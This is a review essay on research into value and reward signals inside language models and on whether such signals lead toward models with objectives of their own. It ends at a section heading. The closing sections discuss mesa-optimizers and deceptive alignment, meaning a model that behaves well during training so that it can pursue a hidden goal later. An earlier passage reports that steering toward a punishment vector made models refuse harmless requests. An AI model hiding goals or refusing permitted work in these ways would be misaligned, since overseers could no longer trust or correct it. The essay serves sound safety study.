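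The word network result also has a simpler explanation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *ICLR* that a language model's activations come to mirror the layout of a network after the model reads a long enough random walk through it. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that a basic copying rule is enough to solve such tasks: if B followed A earlier, the model predicts B the next time A appears. Disabling the attention heads that apply this rule made the model much worse at the task.

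In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both accounts in Llama-3.1-8B. They had the model read walks on a grid or a ring made of the same kinds of words, then copied activations from one prompt into another. This made the model more likely to predict connections from the first prompt's layout, including some that never appeared in the second prompt. Copying earlier pairs of words cannot explain this result. The model evidently represents something about the whole layout, but it could have learned to do so without TD errors.

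The interventions by Demircan and colleagues show that the deleted features matter, but not exactly what they represent. The control features, which were the least correlated with TD errors, may have been nearly inactive, in which case deleting them would have little effect whatever they represented. A stronger control would delete unrelated features that are equally active. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) illustrates the risk of inferring what a feature represents from the effect of deleting it. Deleting a feature that tracked uncertainty in Llama 3.1 70B made most of the model's answers invalid, so the feature may have been necessary for answering at all.

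### Base models and imitated learners

Demircan and colleagues describe Llama as trained only to predict the next token, but they do not specify whether they used the base model or the instruction-tuned one. Meta released both under similar names. If it was the instruction-tuned one, post-training could have strengthened the features or even created them. Kowalyshyn and colleagues did use a base model, so next-token pretraining can teach a model to pick up the structure of a task from its prompt. But their task had no rewards, so it could not show whether a base model computes values. Repeating the Two-Step Task on both versions of Llama would be a simple way to find out.

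Even a base model's training data probably includes textbooks and code about Q-learning. The Two-Step prompt opens with "You are an optimal reinforcement learning agent", which may lead the model to imitate one. In Grid World, the values belonged to the agents whose moves Llama was predicting, and in the Two-Step Task they belonged to the character that the prompt described. Choosing high-value moves in these tasks therefore isn't evidence that Llama wanted the points.

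Language models are often poor at this kind of learning. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), they tend to stick with the option that has given the highest reward so far instead of trying alternatives. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the same tendency in reasoning models, which avoided uncertain options more than any of the predictive statistical methods in the comparison, even though 92% of their written reasoning mentioned exploring. Their choices are consistent with estimating each option's value and picking the highest, but reasoning models have usually been trained with reinforcement learning, so this pattern may not come from pretraining.

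### After the prompt ends

The values Llama computes in these tasks are temporary. If one prompt shows that going right from the apple earns 9 points, Llama's estimate of the move's value exists only in the activations for that prompt. The same move can be worth nothing in a new prompt, and nothing from the first game carries over unless someone includes it in the new prompt or trains the model on it.

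The weights store only the method for computing such values, and it is unclear how general that method is. Demircan and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each task, so they could not establish whether the same features track TD errors in all three. They acknowledge this limitation and propose training autoencoders on a wide range of tasks. Different features for each task would mean that Llama has several task-specific ways of predicting learners, while a shared feature would be closer to a general-purpose value signal, such as the value axis that Jiang and colleagues built from reward-guessing conversations.

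## Signals of the model's own chance of success

Llama's TD-like features depended on points listed in the prompt. A model solving a math problem has no such points, but it could still have an internal signal of how likely its solution is to be correct. Three studies from 2026 found signals resembling this. Most of the models had been post-trained, in some cases with rewards for correct answers, so the findings don't show that next-token prediction produced the signals.

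### How prediction could produce such a signal

Although pretraining never scores a model on whether its own solutions are right, much of the training text comes from people whose success affects what they write. They hesitate when unsure, correct themselves after a mistake, and report whether their answer turned out to be right.

Suppose one in five worked solutions on a website contains a mistake by the third line. The next word after that line is "wait" in 30% of the solutions with a mistake and 2% of the others. A model that can't detect mistakes gives "wait" a probability of 7.6% every time, and its average loss on whether "wait" comes next is 0.27. A model that detects every mistake has an average loss of 0.20. Next-token training therefore favours a feature that detects when a solution contains a mistake.

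When the model writes a solution, its own text takes the place of the author's. A feature that detects other people's mistakes can also detect the model's, and it will make the word "wait" more likely after them too. The value that the model estimates for the author then also serves as an estimate of its own chance of success, without a separate mechanism for self-monitoring.

The probability that a solution in a text is correct can differ from the model's own chance of solving the problem. Textbook solutions are nearly always correct, so a model predicting a textbook should assign a high probability of success even if the problem is far too hard for the model to solve. To predict its own failure, it would also need information about its own abilities.

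Next-token training gives a model some information about its chance of success on short answers. If the training text answers trivia questions correctly, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often it is right, so a model that gives its best one-word answers a probability of 60% should be right about 60% of the time. For a long proof, no single next-token prediction gives the probability that the final result is correct.

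### Predicting correctness from the question

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an extra output on a language model to predict whether the model could answer a question correctly. This was supervised training on value labels. In later studies, researchers trained probes on models with frozen weights.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters after each model read a question but before it wrote anything. A linear probe trained on trivia questions predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, including on other datasets of factual questions. The probe predicted this better than the models' stated confidence did.

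Such a probe might be detecting how hard the question is. People and models both tend to fail on hard questions, and text about a hard question differs from text about an easy one, so representing difficulty can help a model predict text regardless of its own abilities.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) compares its probe with a crude measure of difficulty, the length of the question. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. MATH500 contains competition-style mathematics problems, and ARC is a multiple-choice science test.

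| Model | Probe, MATH500 | Question length, MATH500 | Probe, ARC | Question length, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The probe did better on average (0.67 against 0.62), but question length beat it on both tests for the smallest model. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because Xu and colleagues reported its score at whichever setting worked best. The probability of the first token of the answer scored 0.48, which fits the point about long solutions, since the model can assign a high probability to the first token without being likely to finish the answer correctly.

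*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained separate probes to predict the model's success and the question's difficulty for people, as measured by their test results. A linear probe predicted human difficulty about as well as a more flexible nonlinear one. Success was harder to predict when a model reasoned at length before answering. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning setting, the AUC on one measure of success was 0.64 with a linear probe and 0.76 with a nonlinear one. On another measure, the nonlinear probe lost more accuracy than the linear one. The activations at the end of a question may contain less information about success when the model has yet to do most of its reasoning.

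If a signal changes while the model is answering a single question, the question's difficulty can't explain the change. Two studies from 2025 that Jiang and colleagues cite looked for signals within the response. Anum Afzal and colleagues found that before a model finishes its written reasoning, its activations indicate whether that reasoning will reach the correct answer. Anqi Zhang and colleagues found that a reasoning model's activations encode whether its next answer will be correct.

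### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues defined value as the probability that a model will reach a correct answer from the current point. They trained a small two-layer network to estimate this from the activations at one of the model's layers, using temporal-difference (TD) learning with a reward of 1 for each correct solution. Their main models were versions of Qwen-2.5 that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. They also tested instruction-tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

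They motivated the search with the link between logits and soft values, which they offer as an intuition. The link couldn't be a proof because of Cao and colleagues' theorem, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

In this study, a *neuron* is one number in a layer's activations. The researchers ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input. The probe's accuracy hardly fell even with less than 1% of the neurons left, and the researchers called these remaining neurons *value neurons*. On another set of mathematics problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of the model's response, when the whole solution was available. A small fraction of the neurons is evidently enough to predict success, though the others may contain the same information.

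The researchers then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. The intact model solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems. The table shows its accuracy after various deletions of the same size.

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
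| Neurons most useful for a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

Deleting the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy by 40.2 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 16.0 points on ARC. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest from these results that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

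Deleting the value neurons in layer 5 left the model solving almost nothing, though a model that had only lost its estimate of success should still be able to do arithmetic. This suggests that the neurons may instead carry information that the model needs for reasoning in general, and that also predicts whether the reasoning will succeed. The comparison with factual recall doesn't rule this out, because a mathematics solution can run to hundreds of tokens, which gives a small disturbance more chances to cause a mistake than in a factual answer, which may take only a few.

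Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and identify two confounds. Probes trained on different sets of solutions might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with ones whose activations are unusually large, which a network may need for many purposes. They deleted four known kinds of unusual or critical components in layer 2, and the most damaging of these deletions lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes the second confound less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also say that an independent, preregistered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

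Setting activations to zero is crude because a neuron may rarely take that value. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) instead replaced activations with their average over 200 trials, split equally among caught errors, missed errors, accepted correct answers and wrongly rejected correct answers. This removes information about the particular trial while keeping activations closer to their usual range. The average doesn't represent medium confidence, just as averaging the representations of "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't give "mediocre". Replacing the value neurons' activations with their average would be a fairer test than setting them to zero.

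### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues also looked for TD errors while a model was solving a problem. At each paragraph break, they had the model finish the solution several times and counted how often the answer was correct. If 40% of the continuations succeed before a paragraph and 90% succeed after it, the TD error for that paragraph is about +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors and named its most important inputs *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells whose firing resembles a TD error.

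Because the question is the same before and after each paragraph, its difficulty can't account for the change. But the probe's predictions matched the measured errors only modestly, with a rank correlation of 0.28 in the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged across all layers. The researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. When they lowered this threshold to 10 points, the correlation fell to 0.15.

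In the published examples, the activation of one dopamine neuron rose sharply when a model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dropped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. Setting the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers to zero shifted these peaks and troughs, while deleting random neurons had little effect. But deleting value neurons also badly disrupts the model's reasoning, so this result doesn't establish that the dopamine neurons compute their signal from a value estimate.

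The probe still improved accuracy in an experiment where a model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and the probe chose which one to keep. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% using the model's own estimate of whether each candidate was correct. The probe and the search procedure made the choices, so the result doesn't show that a model uses the signal to choose its own next step.

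### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang and colleagues looked for a single direction in the activations of the post-trained Qwen3-8B. They started from 300 conversations about a guessing game in which the player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player discovers the criterion, and from then on satisfies it on the first attempt with every new paragraph.

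The researchers took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the token that satisfied the criterion. In a sentence like "The train was late – we missed the film", the player has succeeded once the dash appears. The *value axis* is the average activation after that point minus the average before it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in imitation of Qwen's style, so the axis comes from Qwen processing a character's success in a transcript, not from Qwen playing the game itself.

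On 25 new criteria, the axis distinguished tokens after the point of success from those before it with an AUC above 0.95. But the tokens after success also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked only position would also pass this test. Rofin and colleagues found that even a small model represents how far through a story it is. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the axis may have introduced irrelevant components. Their tests outside the game are more informative.

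One analysis used 4,550 attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About a third contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". These attempts had lower values on the axis than others of the same length, and the value dropped sharply just before the model changed course. The researchers could also use the axis to predict the model's reply when they asked whether its answer was correct (AUC above 0.75), and the pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. A feature that only made the word "wait" more likely would show the same drop, but it would not so easily explain the results from these questions.

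These AIME tests compare the axis with the model's confidence and self-correction, not with whether its answers were right. The code tests come closer to measuring actual success. For 225 programming problems, the researchers gave Qwen correct solutions and damaged versions of them. The correct versions usually scored higher on the axis, and since both versions answered the same problem, difficulty can't explain the difference.

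The results for different types of damage are less reassuring. The gap was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations) and next largest when they replaced the variable names with single letters (0.69). Real bugs and syntax errors produced smaller gaps, even though a bug stops a program from working and consistently renaming variables doesn't. The axis seems to respond partly to whether code looks normal, which is a useful but imperfect clue to whether it will work.

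Steering Qwen along the axis also affected behaviour other than the backtracking described earlier. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to predict that a half-finished solution would succeed, and its programs became shorter, with fewer comments. Steering towards low value produced longer programs with rambling explanations. These effects resemble those of raising or lowering a writer's confidence.

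### Raising the signal without improving the solution

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 versions of Qwen to prefer one word, such as "accordion", when choosing from a short list. They used direct preference optimisation, which has no term for estimating value. After training, the models chose the preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The share of trials in which that word scored highest on the value axis rose from 21% to 36.2%, and 44 of the 50 models showed an increase.

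The change carried over to programming. When the researchers told a model to use its preferred word in the names of its functions and variables, it wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as if they had steered it towards high value. For models trained to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect.

Calling a variable "vase" can't make an algorithm more likely to work, so if the axis measures the chance of solving the programming problem, preference training made it inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis more broadly, as a shared signal of progress towards whatever goals the model has from its prompt or its training. On their reading, using the preferred word counts as progress on one goal and also raises confidence about another. Under either interpretation, the signal can change without any change in the model's actual chance of success on a task.

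After fine-tuning on example answers from part of GSM8K or ARC, Qwen's values also rose on the correct answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not on a different mathematics benchmark. The model may have become better at those questions, or the style of the answers may have become more familiar.

The same experiments produced a second direction, which behaves more like a measure of desirability. Jiang and colleagues built this *boundary axis* by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovers the criterion with the next one, written after the first positive feedback. Steering a word in the user's list along the boundary axis raised the rate at which Qwen chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%, whereas steering it along the value axis had not made Qwen choose it more often.

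The researchers suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval. The effect is small, and their selection prompt asked for the item that "stands out", so a direction that made a word more noticeable could have the same result. Still, this is closer to a value that guides choices than anything they found with the value axis.

### Reward and punishment in a neutral maze

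In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) began with rewards and asked which existing features of a model reinforcement learning uses. They found what they call a *functional welfare* axis, a representation of how well or badly things are going for a system relative to its goals. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

Researchers trained language models to move through a maze made of emoji. In the main version, reaching a triangular ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt was neutral. They chose these symbols because none has strong emotional associations. After training, they averaged the activations for moves leading to each kind of tile. The reward vector is the average for rewarded moves minus the average for the other two kinds, and the punishment vector is calculated the same way for punished moves.

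The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, partly because each was computed by subtracting the other's activations. But *How's it going?* also computed them by subtracting only the activations for neutral moves, and they remained nearly opposite.

Outside the maze, the punishment vector promoted words for failure and impossibility, and it aligned with the model's representations of negative emotions. Adding it to a model's activations made the model describe itself more gloomily, backtrack excessively, show more uncertainty and refuse more harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Han and colleagues got the same results when they swapped the rewarded and punished emoji, so the effects don't depend on a hidden association with rulers or card indexes.

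The effects also largely survived when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. This suggests that the model doesn't need a reward to connect the maze with the welfare axis. Learning which moves to make may be enough, since a trained model that steps onto the wrong tile has in effect made a mistake.

The most important result for next-token prediction came from models that had never trained on the maze. When Han and colleagues extracted the vectors from a maze-trained model and added them to the original model's activations, they changed its mood, confidence, backtracking and refusals. The vectors also tracked whether the original model's answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions were correct, but not the maze's rewards, which that model had no information about.

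### Confidence, mood or success

The maze study included Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model that can state its confidence. Han and colleagues found that the axis distinguished right answers from wrong ones even when the model was equally confident in both, which it should not do if it represented only confidence. The axis therefore seems to carry some information about correctness that their measure of confidence did not capture. This conclusion depends on the quality of that measure, because a cruder one would miss more of the model's confidence, which the axis could still reflect.

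The evidence about mood is harder to interpret because the punishment vector could be a general feature for negative sentiment, which would explain both its alignment with negative emotions and its effect on self-descriptions. The neutral emoji show only that the sentiment didn't come from the maze's symbols. The axis also tracks correct answers to mathematics questions, which is better evidence against this reading because right and wrong answers there rarely differ in emotional tone.

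Pretraining could explain all these effects if it gives the model a feature for *things going badly* in a text. In stories, diaries and help forums, people whose plans are failing tend to sound unhappy, doubt themselves, change their approach and give up. A single feature for failure would help the model predict all of these behaviors. The feature would also be active when the model detects a mistake in its own solution, which would explain why the feature tracks correctness.

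This explanation is an alternative to a special mechanism for monitoring the model's own progress. The network would still represent a value, since an estimate of how things are going for a character is the modelled agent's value. However, a story feature, like the sentiment neuron in the network trained on Amazon reviews, may only be responding to an outcome that the text has already made obvious.

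Several results suggest that these signals are linked to the assistant's own progress rather than to failure in general. After Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer a word, the share of trials in which that word had the highest value rose from 24.1% to 35.9% in ten of the models when the word appeared in the assistant's reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it appeared in the user's message. A feature that represented anything good or bad in the text should have changed in both places, as the boundary axis did. The TD errors that Xu and colleagues measured are also forecasts, because they depend on what the model would write next.

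The welfare axis may combine a model's ability to detect that it is failing with its reactions to failure, such as refusing harmless requests or losing confidence when its answers are right. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* argues that it does, and that an intervention that makes a model more cheerful might therefore also make it worse at detecting its own mistakes. On this view, only the ability to detect failure resembles a value estimate, and steering experiments that measure refusals or mood mainly test the reactions.

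A useful test would use text in which mood and success differ, such as a narrator cheerfully giving a wrong proof or complaining throughout a correct one. The signal would be tracking success if it followed the validity of the proof, and mood if it followed the narrator's tone. The model could also write about someone else's failure while doing its own task well, for example by correctly summarising a report on a bankrupt company.

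### Comparing base and post-trained models

Jiang and colleagues applied the value axis from the post-trained Qwen3-8B to the base version, though they did not test whether pretraining or post-training produced the axis. They scored 57,432 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, using the activations just before each reply. In the post-trained model, 33% of the prompts in the highest-scoring quarter were requests to extract information from a text, compared with none in the lowest-scoring quarter. The highest-scoring prompts were also less open-ended and less often politically sensitive. None of these trends appeared in the base model.

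They conclude that post-training created the trends, which is a narrower claim than saying it created the axis. A base model's training text includes many writers who readily answer questions about Taiwan, so the model has no particular basis for predicting that an assistant will struggle with one. Post-training may have linked an existing signal to the requests that the assistant handles well or badly. The base model might also have a similar signal in a different direction, which an axis taken from the post-trained model would miss. Building a separate axis from the base model's activations on the same guessing-game conversations would test this.

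Han and colleagues make the strongest case for pretraining. They report that their vectors also have effects in models that had only been pretrained. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the version of the study presented at ICML 2026, argues that the representation exists before reinforcement learning uses it. This fits the story explanation well, since a base model should be able to continue a text in the voice of someone who is failing. It is weaker evidence that the model accurately estimates its own chance of success, for which the tracking of correct answers in a pretrained-only model matters more than changes in its tone.

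Xu and colleagues fitted value probes to the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and to two versions of it trained with different reinforcement learning procedures, then checked whether the probes relied on the same neurons. Of the 1% of neurons that the base model's probe relied on most, about 44% were also in the top 1% for one version and 45% for the other. Random selection would give about 1%. The two reinforcement-trained versions shared only about 38% of their top neurons with each other.

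The base model shares many of the value neurons, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had created them. But the confound about large activations applies here too. Neurons that are unusually active in a base model may well stay that way after fine-tuning, and the probes could have selected them in all three models for that reason. The overlap in selected neurons also doesn't measure how accurately each probe predicted success. Dong and colleagues' probes also worked on base models, which is a different kind of support.

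*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) argues that reasoning training reuses representations already present in the base model. Jiang and colleagues group it with other studies that found directions controlling reasoning and self-correction. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that training reorganises the whole reasoning process. It describes a model's written reasoning as a series of switches between hidden modes, and compares base and reasoning-trained models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning-trained models switched between modes in more clearly differentiated patterns, and transplanting their dynamics into base models improved those models' results on difficult problems.

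The two accounts are compatible. A base model could already represent that a solution is going wrong, while reasoning training changes what the model does next, for example by making it more likely to stop and try another method. In the earlier example, a predictor writes "wait" after 30% of mistakes because people do, whereas training on correct answers would favor writing it after nearly all of them.

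Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, looked for features that reinforcement learning on mathematics had added to Qwen3-4B. Some appeared consistently when they repeated the analysis with different random seeds, but deleting these features had no detectable task-specific effect compared with deleting random features of similar size. We would expect this if the training mostly reused existing features, although a test on 100 paired examples could miss a small effect. Qwen3-4B had probably also been through post-training before the experiment, so the existing features need not have come from pretraining.

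A model that has only been pretrained may still have learned indirectly from reinforcement learning. Recent pretraining data can include text written by chat models, some of which learned from rewards to question their own work and backtrack. A base model that predicts this text well could acquire the same signals by imitation. Repeating these tests on a base model whose training data predates such chat models would rule this out.

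## Does a value estimate lead towards a model with its own objective?

A base model could accurately estimate how well things are going in a text without doing anything to improve them. People in AI safety who worry about such estimates mostly worry that training might add mechanisms that use them to pursue goals. Others expect the estimates to only help with prediction, however accurate they become.

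### What a value estimate lacks

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimizer*. It calls a system an *optimizer* if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer.

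A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that earns rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The program might learn to head for doors or for anything red, and it would behave the same in training either way. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

Reliably producing a result doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Inverse reinforcement learning could still assign it an objective, such as behaving like a bottle cap. The online essay *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly argues that a utility function can describe what a purely predictive language model does, but that calling the model an agent for that reason is misleading. Many different soft values also fit the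 same predictions, so evidence that a model has its own objective has to come from inside the network.

Suppose a network predicts the player in the state Right of the two-move game, and its activations contain an accurate estimate of the player's chance of winning. The table shows what else the network would need to pursue winning as its own objective.

| Ingredient | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
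| Search over options | The network represents only that the player wins 30% of the time from here | It compares pushing (90%) with waiting (10%) |
| Choice by score | It predicts "wait" three times in four, as the player does | It outputs "push" because pushing wins more often |
| One objective across contexts | It tracks whatever each player wants, even if that is to lose | It favours winning, whoever is playing |
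| Persistence against prediction | It stops favouring "push" where this makes its predictions worse | It keeps favouring "push" anyway |

The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires only that the network search through options and choose among them by score. Its objective can even be the same as its training objective. But without the other two ingredients, the network would be pursuing either accurate prediction or the goals of whichever player it was predicting.

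There is little evidence that networks trained only to predict choose between options by scoring them. Leela seems to compare two lines of play in some puzzles, but it learned from the results of searches, and the Sokoban agent learned to plan from rewards. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition, which makes it hard to establish whether a given network is one.

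### Optimization that serves prediction

Some researchers use "mesa-optimization" more loosely, for a learning algorithm that a network runs while processing its input. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers that followed hidden rules. In the simplest case, each state was a linear function of the one before.

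Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. A network could look for the multiplier Φ that gives the smallest error on the steps so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σₜ (sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ)²

At Φ = 0, the gradient is −42. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.04 gives Φ = 1.68, which predicts 13.4 as the next number. Further steps bring Φ closer to 2 and the prediction closer to 16.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single layer of linear attention can carry out a step like this without changing the network's weights. The one-layer networks they trained did almost exactly that. In standard transformers, the early layers paired each state with the one before it, which turned the prompt into a small training set. Transformers with three or seven attention layers then predicted about as accurately as three or seven steps, respectively, of a more elaborate version of the algorithm.

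*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the starting points of its training sequences meet a certain condition. Recovering the true rule that generates the sequences requires a stronger condition, so the transformer can learn an optimizer that fails to find that rule.

Next-token training can therefore produce optimization inside a network. But these networks search for the settings of a small model of the sequence that minimize its past prediction error. They don't compare outputs by their consequences. Doing well on this inner objective generally helps with the training objective, so there is little conflict between the two. The same is true of a transformer that uses TD learning to estimate values from its prompt, unless something also uses those values to choose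 its outputs.

### Characters with goals

The argument that value estimates are harmless usually starts from the *simulator view*, which treats a language model as a general rule for continuing text, separate from the characters in the text. The characters can have goals, and the same model can continue the words of two characters who want opposite things.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model, a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model needs information about both characters' prospects. The weak reference helps David and hurts Linda, so if the model estimates value here, the estimates are relative to each character's goals.

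*No, really, it predicts next tokens*, an online essay, applies this idea to an extreme case. It calls the characters "masks" and argues that masks can have goals while the model only predicts. It imagines a model that will be shut off forever unless its next word is "no", at a point where the character would reply with a song lyric. The essay argues that the model will output the lyric even if it has all this information, and that it would output "no" only if the character would.

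The essay doesn't conclude that language models are safe. If a character would write text intended to take over the world, a good predictor will write that text. A comment on *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, another essay in defence of predictors, describes a model that imitates a committee of ten smart people talking at 1,000 times normal speed. The essay's author agrees with the comment that, with internet access, such a model could pursue plans in the real world without having any objective beyond those of the people it imitates.

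Another objection is that some predictions may be too hard to make without an internal search. A commenter on *No, really, it predicts next tokens* argues that a model can't reliably name the best move in a chess position unless it does something like planning. Predicting code or a mathematical proof can also require a lot of computation between one token and the next. The loss depends only on the predictions, so it places few direct limits on an internal planner's objective.

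In the essay's account, any such planning belongs to the mask. The disagreement is partly about where the mask ends and the model begins, and the 2019 definition helps somewhat because it depends only on what the network computes. If a network predicts a grandmaster by comparing moves and outputting the one with the highest value, it meets the definition while it does this. But the objective is still the grandmaster's. On the opponent's turn, an accurate predictor has to choose moves that are good for the other side.

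### Learning from text that does not respond

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, denies that next-token prediction gives a model a goal. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that predicting the next token is a language model's goal, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." Because the training text is fixed, training never compares the consequences of different predictions.

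Sutton also argued that language models only mimic people who have a model of the world, and do not have one themselves. That claim is hard to reconcile with the board representations found in networks trained on Othello and chess moves. But his point about goals doesn't depend on that claim, since a network can represent a board in detail without preferring either side to win.

Patel then said that systems that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, because it is "in some way given that goal". His objection therefore applies to pretraining, but less to models that have also had reinforcement learning.

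Even in pretraining, the loss doesn't determine how a network makes its predictions. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that brains also learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, yet people doing algebra think about algebra rather than about their next sensory input. He also cites Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks. Claude represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve in six dimensions and compares it with other quantities by rotating the curve, a method the training objective doesn't specify.

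Alexander was answering people who think language models are "just" next-token predictors. His analogy with evolution could support the conclusion that the models have objectives of their own, though he does not claim this. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced people with many other goals, including monks who choose celibacy. A commenter on *No, really, it predicts next tokens* draws the conclusion explicitly, arguing that an internal planner would have no reason to adopt accurate prediction as its own goal.

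Animals that looked for food and mates left more descendants, so evolution favoured brains that steered towards particular outcomes. But pretraining favours only accurate predictions of text that the network can't affect. Reinforcement learning is much more like evolution, because the results of a model's own outputs determine how its weights change.

### What training would remove

Training also limits how far a network can depart from accurate prediction. *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* points out that the loss evaluates every token immediately. If a network predicts a game of 80 moves, it gets 80 corrections. A program that learns only from the result gets one number for the whole game, which leaves it far more freedom in how it plays. The program also has to learn to value intermediate steps, such as winning a piece, because they lead to a reward later.

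The essay argues that such dense feedback leaves a predictor little room for other goals, but it also describes how one might still form. Part of the network would have to face a problem like reinforcement learning, with many internal steps before any feedback. That part might then learn to pursue some intermediate result. Training would keep it as long as it improved some predictions, and it could gradually take over other predictions.

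The essay considers it possible but unlikely that a predictor would develop an internal planner with its own goal. The planner would have to predict better than any alternative that fits the loss more closely. It would also have to keep its mistaken goal while becoming capable enough to hide that goal wherever acting on it would hurt the predictions. The essay's forecast is that, outside the training data, a predictor will produce badly calibrated nonsense more often than it will competently pursue a different goal. The essay calls for experiments to test this.

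Corrections can remove only behaviour that occurs during training. In the state Right, giving "push" a probability of 90% instead of 25% raises the average loss by about 1.2. If a network did this in one position in 100,000, its overall loss would rise by about 0.00001. If it did this only in situations absent from training, the training loss would not change. However, weak pressure to remove a behaviour doesn't explain how it arose. Something else would have to produce it, such as a planner that was useful for other predictions.

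A model could also predict well because it has another goal. In *deceptive alignment*, a model behaves as its training demands because this helps it survive training and pursue its own objective later. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is less likely for a predictor than for a model trained to satisfy human preferences. Once a network has a good model of the world, the goal of predicting the next token takes very little extra information to specify, while human preferences take much more. A simple rival goal therefore has a greater advantage over human preferences than over next-token prediction.

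They add that deceptive alignment requires a model to have an objective that extends into the future and information about its own situation. Pretraining doesn't directly reward either, although information about its situation could eventually help a model predict text about AI. These arguments depend on which solutions are simplest for gradient descent, and nobody can yet measure this for goals in a large network.

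### Parts that an optimizer could reuse

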